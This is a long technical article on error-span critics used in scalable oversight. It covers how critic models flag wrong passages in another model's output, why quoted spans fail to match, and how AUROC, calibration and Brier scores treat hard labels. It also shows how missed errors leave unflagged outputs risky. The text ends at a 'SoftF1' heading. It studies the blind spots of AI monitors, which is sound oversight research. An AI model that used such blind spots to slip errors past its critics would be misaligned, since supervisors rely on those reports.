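# Error-span critics: what hard flags on language-model outputs tell a supervisor

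## What an error-span critic does

An error-span critic is a language model that reads another model's output and marks the passages that are wrong. Each marked passage, called an error span, is a continuous stretch of the output, such as a miscalculated line in a proof or an invented date in a biography. Some other critics describe the errors in prose instead. The supervisor is whatever acts on the critic's report, which may be a person checking the answer, a second model that grades it, or a training procedure that adjusts the first model.

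Supervisors want critics because model outputs get harder to check as models improve. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, but this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to do so reliably. Scalable oversight methods help people judge model outputs they could not reliably judge unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) lists critique by AI alongside amplification, which splits a hard task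 into simpler ones, and debate, which puts competing arguments before a human judge.

Using an error-span critic assumes that checking its reports is easier than doing the original task. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of code, where confirming a reported bug takes less work than finding one. The assumption covers only the errors that the critic reports. If it reports none, the supervisor has nothing to confirm and must still do the original task.

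### Comments, quotations and bare marks

Critics differ in whether they mark the text they criticize. Those of Saunders and colleagues wrote free-form comments. One comment says that a summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft should mention the game. No passage in the summary is false, so there is nothing for a span to cover. The critic of McAleese and colleagues quotes a section of the answer and explains underneath what is wrong with it. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, similarly records the exact erroneous substring and the reason it is wrong.

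Bare span marks give no reason for the objection. Under one prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a model marking translation errors must return the exact faulty text with a category and a severity, without any explanation, or an empty list if there is no error. Software can easily count and compare such marks, but a human reader sees where the objection is and has to work out the reason for it.

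An empty list of error spans also serves as both a critique and a judgment that the output has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues separated the two, with one task to write a critique and another to say whether the answer contained any flaw. For theQ second task, the researchers also read a probability off the model. With span marks, users usually infer from the critique whether the output has a flaw. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), for instance, labels a translated segment error-free when no detected error is left after the system merges its findings.

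Span marking began in machine translation, with human annotators. Researchers were sorting translation errors into classes by 2006, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). The dominant scheme in recent years is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error span and give it a category and a severity. Lommel and colleagues proposed MQM in 2014 and Freitag and colleagues refined it in 2021, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). MQM is slow and needs trained experts, so Kocmi and colleagues dropped the categories. Their annotators mark spans as minor or major errors and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Ranking translation systems by these overall scores matched the expert reference more closely than ranking them by scores computed from the marks alone, so the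 marks did not capture everything the annotators considered. Automatic systems adopted the human formats. A 2023 shared task, described in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), required an OK or BAD label on every word as well as error spans, and *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) applied large language models to this kind of fine-grained evaluation. OpenAI's critique models of 2022 and 2024 came out of work on assisting human evaluators.

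### From a quotation to token labels

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two lines in TokenHD, a system for locating errors in mathematical solutions and code. Its term "hallucination" includes errors of logic and arithmetic. The prompt requires a critic to go through a solution step by step, find every distinct error, and copy each faulty passage exactly. The passage should be complete enough to make sense, so a single symbol is not enough. If the solution is entirely correct, the critic answers "No errors!".

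In an invented problem, pens cost 3 dollars each, the shop takes ten percent off, and a customer buys eight. A model answers, "Eight pens cost 24 dollars. Ten percent of 24 is 2.8. The price is 21.2 dollars." The discount should be 2.4 dollars and the price 21.6 dollars.

Suppose the critic returns the passage "Ten percent of 24 is 2.8". A program finds that string in the solution and records where it starts and ends. It then splits the solution into tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. Every token that overlaps the flagged passage gets a 1, and every other token gets a 0. These 1s and 0s are called hard labels. If the critic answers "No errors!", every token gets a 0.

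A detector is a model trained to score each token directly, without quoting the text or writing a critique. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means an error is more likely. The table shows the last two sentences of the solution under three reports, with invented scores for the detector.

| Token | Critic flags one passage | Critic answers "No errors!" | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
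| percent | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| of | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| is | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| price | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| dollars | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The "No errors!" column is a total miss because the output contains an error but receives no flag. A correct solution would get the same column. The flagged passage may be a partial miss, in which the critic catches some errors and overlooks others, because the wrong price is unmarked. Whether the price counts as a separate error is a matter of convention, and the rubric that Min and colleagues gave their human annotators supports both answers. It told them to mark an error and the later error it causes, but also to mark a later step only if it adds an independent mistake.

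Three measures recur in the literature. Precision is the share of flagged text that is wrong. Coverage, or recall, is the share of real errors that the critic flags. If the two wrong numbers are the only real errors in the example, the critic's coverage is one half, because it flagged one of them, and its precision is one sixth, because only one of its six flagged tokens is wrong. Calibration applies to graded scores and means that stated confidence matches the frequency of errors, so about 70% of the tokens that a detector scores at 0.7 should be wrong. A detector can score faulty tokens above sound ones and still be badly calibrated, for example if half of the tokens it scores at 0.9 are correct.

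A critic's precision and coverage also depend on who decided what the real errors are. When Kocmi and colleagues had two groups of annotators apply the same protocol to the same translations, one group marked 0.45 spans per segment and the other marked 1.00. In an earlier campaign, experts using MQM had marked 3.37. The same critic could therefore appear to flag too many errors when scored against the first group and to miss many when scored against the experts.

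Span boundaries also add some noise. Under the overlap rule, a token counts as flagged if it shares even one character with a flagged passage. Huang and Lane (2026) apply the same rule to human marks and model predictions in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that covers six kinds of text generation, and name ambiguous span boundaries as a remaining difficulty for evaluation. Štulc and Drchal (2026) report in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* that 22% of the spans in one set of translation errors begin or end inside a word.

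Graded values can also come from counting votes. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task on hallucinated spans, several people annotated each answer. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span counted as a hard label if more than half of the annotators marked it, and as a soft label, with a probability reflecting the votes, if at least one did. *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used a single model to decide what to flag. Where the task asked for probabilities, it gave flagged characters a 1 and all others a 0, so its scores were in a graded format but took only two values.

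### When the quotation does not match

The search for the quoted string works only if the critic quotes the solution exactly, and critics often do not. Suppose the critic in the example writes "10% of 24 is 2.8". It has found the error, but that string does not appear in the solution. The search fails, every token gets a zero, and the supervisor sees the same result as if the critic had written "No errors!"

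Min and colleagues measured how often their four critics quoted the solution verbatim. On average, 64% of the quoted passages matched exactly. The rest usually differed slightly, in formula formatting or paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 matched in 96% of cases, o4-mini in 83%, QwQ-32B in 44%, and the weakest, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, in 27%. Copying accurately is a different skill from finding errors, since o4-mini located errors much better than GPT-4.1 in the same study but quoted less exactly. A comparison that discarded unmatched passages would have penalized o4-mini for this.

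To repair the inexact quotations, Min and colleagues give them to o4-mini with the original solution and ask for the closest original text, or for a statement that no reasonable match exists. A program checks whether each returned string occurs in the solution, and o4-mini retries those that fail, for up to three rounds in all. This raises the share of aligned passages to 98% on average and to 96% for the weakest critic, and the procedure drops the rest. Because the program can't check whether a repaired passage is the one the critic meant, the 98% may include some marks in the wrong place.

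An exact quotation can still be ambiguous. In the pen solution, "24" occurs twice, so a critic that returned only "24" would not show which one it was flagging. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) found that 21% of the error spans in a set of English–German translations were not unique, often because they were punctuation marks or short common words. They trained their model to add neighbouring words to any span that occurs more than once until the string is unique.

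False alarms can also remain after the conversion. In an example from *LEMON* (2026), a judging model listed a sentence from a summary as a hallucination, then wrote in the same output that the source text supported it. The parser read only the list and kept the flag. This affected 1.7% of flagged spans.

### Other ways to mark a span

Quoting is one of several formats for marking spans. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts them into three families. In matching, the model lists the text of each span and a program finds it in the input, as in TokenHD. In tagging, the model copies the whole input and puts tags around the spans. In indexing, the model gives the positions of each span's first and last characters.

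Each family relies on something language models do badly. Indexing requires counting, and the positions models give are often little more than guesses. Matching and tagging require exact copying, but models tend to change text as they copy it, fixing typos, altering capitalization, and even correcting false statements. This is a particular problem for a critic, because the text it has to copy contains the mistake.

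Semin and colleagues tested the strategies on four tasks, including detecting translation errors. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and coverage into one number and is high only when both are, and they counted a mark as correct only if its severity label was also right. On translation errors, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the comparison, reached 14.2% with tagging and 7.9% with plain character positions. Tagging was the most consistent strategy overall, though it usually produced the longest output. Semin and colleagues also built LogitMatch, a constrained form of matching that allows the model to write only strings that occur in the input. This guarantees a verbatim quotation, but if the quoted passage occurs more than once, it doesn't identify which occurrence the model meant. Asking for an occurrence number as well ("the second *the*") raised matching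 scores by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial task full of repetitions, but brought no clear gain on translation errors, where most spans are unique.

Štulc and Drchal instead constrained tagging so that, at every step, the model can write only tokens that continue the original text or form a valid tag. This fixes the position of each span as the model writes it. The output failed to reproduce the input in 0.022% of 255,312 runs. With the same prompts but no constraint, the models miscopied the text in 34.6% of outputs, and the scoring discarded every span in those outputs. When the models listed spans with a little surrounding context instead of tagging them, 8.5% of the spans could not be found in the input, and 22.4% on long legal passages. Constrained tagging needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it does not work through a chat interface that returns only text.

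Exact placement helped most where copying had been the obstacle. On learners' essays with grammatical errors, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 36.3% to 50.7%. On translation errors it only went from 13.9% to 14.0%, because the remaining mistakes were about which text is wrong and how badly. Across models, 71.8% of the minor errors were labelled as major. On all six datasets, constrained tagging missed fewer of the reference spans than free tagging or listing with context did, but on most of them it also produced more spurious marks. Štulc and Drchal attribute this to the copying itself, which makes the model decide whether to mark each candidate passage as it reaches it. A critic that only lists errors never has to make those decisions, so it may leave some errors unflagged because of its output format.

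## Theory: what a hard label tells a supervisor and what it leaves out

An invented example shows how a missed error affects the usual measures. Two wrong solutions to mathematics problems each have 100 tokens, 10 of which are erroneous. The critic marks exactly those 10 tokens in the first solution and nothing in the second, so the second is a total miss. A detector scores the erroneous tokens at 0.8 in the first solution and 0.35 in the second, and every correct token in both at 0.05.

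Min and colleagues compute their ranking measures on the pooled tokens of all wrong solutions. The pool in the example has 200 tokens, 20 of them erroneous. The critic flags 10 of the 20 and no correct token, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1. Its F1, computed separately for each solution, is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from scores, so a flagged token counts as 1 and an unflagged token as 0. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn erroneous token scores above a randomly drawn correct one, with ties counting half. If the critic flags half of the errors and no correct tokens, the flagged errors score above every correct token, and the missed errors tie with every correct token. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

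AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common version, average precision, adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall gained there. The critic gains half its recall at a precision of 1. To gain the other half, the supervisor has to treat all 200 tokens as errors, at a precision of 0.1. Average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. With so few steps, the method of calculation matters a lot, and joining the same points with straight lines would give 0.775.

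The detector scores every erroneous token higher than every correct one, so its AUROC and average precision are both 1.0. But if the supervisor flags only tokens that score above 0.5, the flags are identical to the critic's and the average F1 is again 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, the supervisor flags all 20 errors and no correct tokens.

Now suppose the critic had flagged 5 of the 10 erroneous tokens in each solution. Both are partial misses, and the pooled results do not change. But the supervisor is much better off, because each solution now has a flag, and a reader who follows it will see that the solution is wrong.

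| Measure | Critic: all of the first, none of the second | Critic: half of each | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 at threshold 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Mean F1 per solution | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 at threshold 0.5 |
| Solutions with a flag | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 at threshold 0.5 |

Min and colleagues write that when a critic misses an error entirely, every token's score in that sample falls to zero. This is true only if the critic misses every error in the sample. If it misses only some, the sample still provides some signal.

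### AUROC when scores are only 0 or 1

The value of 0.75 follows from a general rule. Let r be the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of correct tokens that it flags. Draw one erroneous and one correct token at random. The erroneous token scores higher if the critic flagged it and left the correct one alone, which has probability r(1 − f). The two tie if the critic flagged both, with probability rf, or neither, with probability (1 − r)(1 − f). Counting ties as half gives

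AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = (r + 1 − f) / 2.

A yes-or-no critic's AUROC is therefore the average of two rates that the supervisor could have read directly. It adds no information about how well the critic ranks tokens, because the critic sorts them into only two groups. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) lists the same average as balanced accuracy.

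Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the identity and warns that the number can mislead. Textbooks often describe AUROC as the chance that a positive case ranks higher than a negative one, without mentioning ties. If ties don't count, that chance is r(1 − f), which is 0.5 for the critic in the example. The two definitions nearly agree for a continuous score, where ties are rare, but can differ widely for a binary predictor. In Muschelli's example with 169 cases, they give 0.604 and 0.364, and two commands in the statistics package Stata return one value each.

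The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A binary predictor has only one real point on it, and most software draws straight lines from that point to the corners. Muschelli objects that the lines suggest operating points that the predictor does not have, and prefers a step function, which gives no credit for ties. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, defend the straight lines. Choosing at random between the rules at a line's two ends, with the right probabilities, can reach any point on it, so they argue that the lines allow a fair comparison between continuous and discrete scores.

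Both are right about the mathematics. In the example, the supervisor could use the mixture to raise recall from 0.5 to 0.75 by flagging a random half of the 190 unmarked tokens. On average, this catches 5 more errors but adds 90 false alarms, which lowers precision from 1 to 0.14. This operating point is achievable, but few supervisors would want it. The step function also has a drawback, since a predictor that gives every token the same score would get an AUROC of 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

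Muschelli also constructs a four-level predictor whose ROC curve matches the binary predictor's, apart from rounding. It offers three thresholds instead of one, but its AUROC is nearly the same, because extra levels raise AUROC only if they help separate errors from correct text. For a fairer comparison, Muschelli suggests comparing the binary predictor's recall and false-alarm rate with those of the continuous predictor at its best threshold. In the example, the detector does better at a threshold of 0.2 and ties at 0.5, so the result depends on whether the supervisor has labelled examples to find the better threshold.

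### What an unflagged output is worth

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe how the critic responds to outputs whose quality is already known. A supervisor has the critic's report and wants to know how likely the output is to be wrong. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticizes researchers' evaluations of medical tests for the same mismatch. A clinician sees the test result and has to predict the illness, so the share of ill people who test positive does not by itself inform the decision.

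Bayes' rule gives the probability that an output contains an error, given whether the critic flagged it. Suppose that 30% of outputs contain an error, and that the critic flags something in 60% of those and in 2% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 300 contain an error, and the critic flags 180 of them and leaves 120 unflagged. Of the 700 clean outputs, it flags 14 and leaves 686 unflagged. So 120 of the 806 unflagged outputs contain an error, or 14.9%, which is about half the original 30%. Of the 194 flagged outputs, 180 contain an error, or about 93%.

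With p for the share of outputs that contain an error, and r and f now applied to whole outputs, the chance that an unflagged output is wrong is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive an equivalent formula for systems that send suspicious answers to a reviewer and release the rest. The error rate among released answers is p(1 − r) divided by the share released, here 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.806. They note that when p and the share reviewed are fixed, this rate depends only on recall, r, so a developer who reports improvements in both recall and the released error rate is reporting the same improvement twice.

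The result depends heavily on p. The table keeps the same critic and changes only how often the outputs are wrong.

| Outputs that contain an error | Wrong among the unflagged | Wrong among the flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 61% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 77% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 93% |
| 60% | 38.0% | 98% |

If a report with any flag counts as 1 and an empty report as 0, the critic's AUROC over outputs is 0.79 in every row. This is why *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* objects that AUROC gives no information about these two columns. Li regards AUROC's independence from the error rate as an advantage, because a measure that changes with the error rate is hard to use for comparing models. Li also argues that the shares in the table are an interpretation of a test result, not a property of the model. That is a good reason to use AUROC when choosing between critics,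 but the supervisor of a particular output still needs the number in the second column.

Finding that number is hard because p is usually unknown where a critic is most useful. Developers measure recall on tasks with known answers and then use the critic on tasks without them. Manski describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers estimate a test's accuracy in special groups of patients and assume that it holds elsewhere. Manski proposes putting bounds on the prevalence and accepting a range as the answer. If between 10% and 40% of outputs are wrong, the example critic leaves between 4.3% and 21.4% errors among the unflagged ones. Recall may also change. If the new errors are subtler and the critic catches only 30% of them, 23% of the unflagged outputs are wrong even at the original error rate.

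These calculations average over all empty reports, but a report can be empty for different reasons. The critic may have found no error because the output was clean, overlooked an error, or had a doubt and left it out. Min and colleagues' prompt gives the critic no way to report such a doubt. The critic may also have found an error but misquoted it, so that the search failed. A supervisor can detect this last case by keeping the critic's original answer and checking whether its list was empty. The other three look the same even in the original answer, unless the critic wrote out its reasoning.

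Adding an option for doubt may help less than expected. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judging models under-use verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them. Outside evidence works better where it exists. When Min and colleagues built their training data, they knew the right answers, so they could identify and remove solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the critics had found no error.

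### Costs and thresholds

Whether a 15% risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong output would do. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* how the losses from each kind of error determine the threshold. Let a false alarm have loss c and a miss have loss 1 − c. If a token has probability p of being wrong, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from flagging it and (1 − c)p from leaving it unflagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c, so with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is c. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, c is 0.1 and the supervisor should flag every token with p above 0.1. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. Manski derives a threshold of the same form for a clinician choosing between treating a patient and waiting.

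A hard label comes with the threshold already applied. The critic's training and prompt wording determine how suspicious a passage must be before the critic flags it, and possibly nobody chose that level deliberately. A supervisor who cares more about missed errors than the critic's developer did cannot lower the threshold afterwards. Rewording the prompt may make the critic flag more, but this takes another run and has no predictable effect on the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

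Suppose that, for the 1,000 outputs from before, a review takes 10 minutes and always finds the error if there is one, and that releasing a wrong output leads to 50 minutes of repairs. Reviewing an output saves time on average when its risk of being wrong is above 10/50, or 20%. Without a critic, every output has a 30% risk, so the supervisor reviews them all, which takes 10,000 minutes. With the critic, the supervisor reviews the 194 flagged outputs and releases the rest. This takes 1,940 minutes of review and 6,000 of repairs, a saving of about 2,000 minutes.

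If a wrong output wastes 100 minutes instead, the threshold falls to 10%. The unflagged outputs, at 15%, are now above it too, so the supervisor has to review everything, and the critic's flags can only show where to look.

Graded scores would help in this second case if they separated safer outputs from riskier ones. Suppose they divide the 806 unflagged outputs into 600 with a 5% risk and 206 with a 44% risk. The supervisor can release the 600, which saves 6,000 minutes of review and causes 30 misses, a loss equivalent to 3,000 minutes. With only empty reports, the supervisor could not tell the two groups apart. Manski cites the general result that additional information, used optimally, never lowers expected welfare. The information raises expected welfare only if it changes a decision.

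Many supervisors have a fixed amount of review time instead of a loss assigned to each error. They rank the outputs by risk and review from the top until time runs out. As Gulati and Wunder note, only the order of the scores matters here, so the scores do not have to be calibrated. Hard labels put flagged outputs ahead of unflagged ones but give no order within either group. A supervisor with time for 300 reviews checks the 194 flagged outputs first, then has to draw the other 106 at random from the unflagged ones. Those 106 reviews find about 16 more errors, for a total of 196 errors in 300 reviews.

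AUROC can also be a poor guide to such a review. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given error rate, AUROC rises and falls with average recall across all review budgets, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their experiments, comparing AUROC did not establish a difference between two scores, but at a 5% budget one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Flores and colleagues cite a related result by Hand (2009) for decisions that share a limited budget. With calibrated scores, AUROC averages the loss from mistakes over thresholds, using weights that come from the distribution of the model's scores, not from the supervisor's losses.

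### Ranking and calibration

The rule that the best threshold equals c works only if the scores are calibrated, and a detector can rank tokens well without being calibrated. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 tokens a score of 0.7 and 700 of them are wrong. If we multiply all its scores by 0.1, those tokens score 0.07, although 70% of them are still wrong, and a supervisor with a threshold of 0.1 ignores all of them. AUROC does not change. Gneiting and Vogel state that ROC curves stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, because such a transformation preserves their order.

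A model can also be calibrated without its confidence ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the wrong answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of calibration. It groups predictions by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual frequency of errors in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth, with 1 for an erroneous token and 0 for a correct one. Lower values are better for both. The table applies both measures to the 200 tokens of the opening example, in which the critic misses the second solution.

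| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's 0s and 1s | 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Detector | 1.0 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| Detector, all scores × 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 for every token | 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |

The critic gives only two scores, yet it is better calibrated here than the detector, which gives graded ones. All the tokens that the detector scored at 0.35 are wrong, so that score was far too low on these two solutions. The critic's only calibration fault is that 10 of the 190 tokens it scored at 0 are wrong. Raising those zeros to 10/190, or about 0.053, would make it perfectly calibrated on this sample, still with only two scores, and leave its AUROC at 0.75.

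The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. If a critic puts the chance of an error at 0.35, reporting 0.35 gives an expected Brier score of 0.2275, while reporting 0 gives a worse score of 0.35. A critic that can answer only 0 or 1 does better with 0, because reporting 1 would give 0.65. It therefore scores best by not flagging errors it considers less than 50% likely, even if the supervisor would want to know about a 35% risk.

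Flores and colleagues connect the Brier score to thresholds by noting that it equals the expected loss from acting on a critic's scores, averaged evenly over all values of c between 0 and 1. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, gives more weight to values of c near 0 or 1, and it is infinite if the critic assigns probability 0 to a single token that is wrong. Assel and colleagues (2017) criticized the Brier score for including values of c that no clinician would consider. In response, Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%.

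The scores of TokenHD's detector are unlikely to be calibrated as they stand. Erroneous tokens are rare, so its training loss gives them more weight. The weight on erroneous tokens is the share of tokens that are correct, and the weight on correct tokens is the share that are erroneous. If 10% of tokens are erroneous, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. For a token with a 10% chance of being wrong, the score that minimizes this loss is

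0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

Under these assumptions, the default threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of 10%, which suits a supervisor for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Min and colleagues chose the weights because they improved detection, and report no measure of calibration.

Labelled examples can correct this. Gneiting and Vogel describe an algorithm that merges neighbouring scores where their order contradicts the data, then replaces each score with the observed frequency of the event. It would undo the multiplication by 0.1, because that multiplication kept the tokens in the same order. Applied to hard labels, the same procedure can only find the right score for each of the two labels, "flagged" and "unflagged". It cannot recover differences among the unflagged tokens, because the labels don't record them.

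### Does the difference lie in the critic's ability?

Min and colleagues compare TokenHD's continuous scores with the 0s and 1s from their critic models, and TokenHD has the highest AUROC on all four benchmarks they report. They anticipate the objection that this puts yes-or-no critics at a disadvantage, but say the asymmetry "reflects a genuine capability difference rather than an unfair evaluation design".

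A supervisor who runs the critic once receives a list of spans that doesn't rank the unmarked passages, and no later calculation can produce a ranking from that list. The detector ranks those passages in a single pass.

However, the AUROC gap does not show that the detector is better at recognizing errors. Rounding the detector's scores in the worked example at 0.5 produces exactly the critic's marks, and the same detector's AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.75. Rounding never raises the AUROC of a detector whose ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always goes with at least as high a risk of error. Some of TokenHD's lead may come from this effect. When Min and colleagues convert TokenHD's scores to flags at a threshold of 0.5, the critic o4-mini has a higher F1 than TokenHD's largest version on all four benchmarks.

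It also matters whether the critic holds graded information that its list leaves out. Saunders and colleagues raised a version of this question in 2022 by measuring the gap between the flaws a model can recognize and those it can describe in a critique. They had the model choose the best of several answers, once by its own judgment of whether each answer had a flaw and once by the severity of its critiques. Choosing by critique severity worked better on three synthetic tasks. Saunders and colleagues caution that a person had checked the critiques for validity, an advantage the model's own judgments lacked.

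More recent studies examine what a model computes before it gives a verdict. A model that answers yes or no first computes a probability for each word, and Gulati and Wunder describe the sampled answer as a "one-bit degradation" of those probabilities. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 7- to 12-billion-parameter models judging mathematical answers. When reviewers could check 5% of the answers, the probes found more of the errors than the yes-or-no probabilities did in all six settings, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports a similar readout whose AUROC rises from 0.741 at the end of the candidate answer to 0.818 just before the verdict. Changing the model's internal state along the direction the readout uses shifts the verdict, so the readout seems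 to be connected to the model's judgment.

These experiments test judgments of whole answers, so they do not prove that a span critic has a usable score for each token. The probes need labelled data and access to the model's weights, and they lost accuracy when Gulati and Wunder moved them to a different dataset and setup. They were also trained on correctness labels, so it is unclear whether they detect that an answer is wrong or only that the judging model treats it as wrong.

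Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, come closer to span marking by changing only the format of the question. They asked two language models to assess their own translations, without telling them whose translations they were. In one prompt, they asked for a list of the spans that the model was not confident about. In others, they asked for a confidence in each word, either as a number from 0 to 1 or as one of six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The table shows averages over five language pairs, with F1 measured on the erroneous tokens.

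| Format | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of doubtful spans | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The same models gave hard or graded output depending on the prompt. They detected errors about equally poorly in every format, but the calibration error of the graded phrases was less than half that of the hard lists. Graded output was not always better calibrated, however. When Marashian and colleagues asked Aya23 for a number for every token instead of every word, its calibration error was 0.48, worse than for its lists. The graded formats also needed many more prompts, one for each word or token.

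A supervisor with access to token probabilities can sometimes get a graded value from a single answer. Models tend to state their confidence using only a few numbers, so *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) computes an expected value from the probabilities of every possible digit, which turns a stated "95%" into a continuous estimate. This may not work for a critic that reasons before it answers. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the judging model wrote out its reasoning first and had already committed to a conclusion before it reached the verdict. The probabilities at the verdict then reflect how certain the model is of repeating that conclusion, and they can be high even if the model wavered earlier. The same may be true of a span critic that works through a solution step by step before answering "No errors!"

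Min and colleagues' argument therefore holds for the output of a single run in their format. It does not show that graded information cannbe obtained from their critics, and they produced graded training labels for TokenHD by averaging repeated critiques from the same critics.

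## Scoring rules: how a missed error or an empty list is counted

Benchmarks for span marking usually compare a critic's flags with a reference, the marks that human annotators made on the same text. Let A be the set of characters that the critic flags and B the set that the annotators marked. The two common measures of overlap are intersection-over-union (IoU) and F1:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

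This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, written in terms of sets. Suppose the annotators mark a 10-character error and the critic flags 10 characters, 5 of them inside the error. IoU is then 5/15, or 0.33, and F1 is 10/20, or 0.5.

On a single text the two measures always rank critics in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Their averages over several texts can disagree. A critic that marks the error in one text perfectly and misses the error in another averages 0.5 on both measures. A critic with an IoU of 0.45 on each text has a lower average IoU (0.45) but a higher average F1 (0.62), because F1 gives more credit for partial overlap.

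Counting characters or tokens also gives long errors more weight than short ones. If a text has one error of 90 tokens and another of 10, a critic that flags only the first has a token recall of 0.9, even though it missed one of the two errors. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) instead averages the fraction of each reference span that the critic flagged, which gives a recall of 0.5 here. Its precision is the average fraction of each flagged span that lies inside a reference span. The paper gives partial credit because the annotators often disagreed about exact boundaries.

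### Four cases

| Critic's list | Reference list | What happened | IoU and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Clean text, no flag | 0/0, set to 1 by convention |
| Empty | Not empty | Total miss | 0 |
| Not empty | Empty | False alarm on a clean text | 0 |
| Not empty | Not empty | Some overlap or none | 0 to 1 |

The formulas give no value when both lists are empty, so benchmark designers have to choose one. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Lee and Yu, 2025) sets IoU to 1 in this case, since the critic and the annotators agree perfectly.

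This convention makes the score jump from 1 to 0 when a critic flags a single character in a clean text. In a text with a 10-character error, flagging one character of the error raises F1 only from 0 to 0.18, and flagging more of it raises F1 gradually. The annotators' choices can cause the same jump, because if they mark one doubtful comma in an otherwise clean text, the score of a critic that returned an empty list drops from 1 to 0. This could happen often where annotators differ as much as Kocmi and colleagues' two groups did.

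### SoftF1

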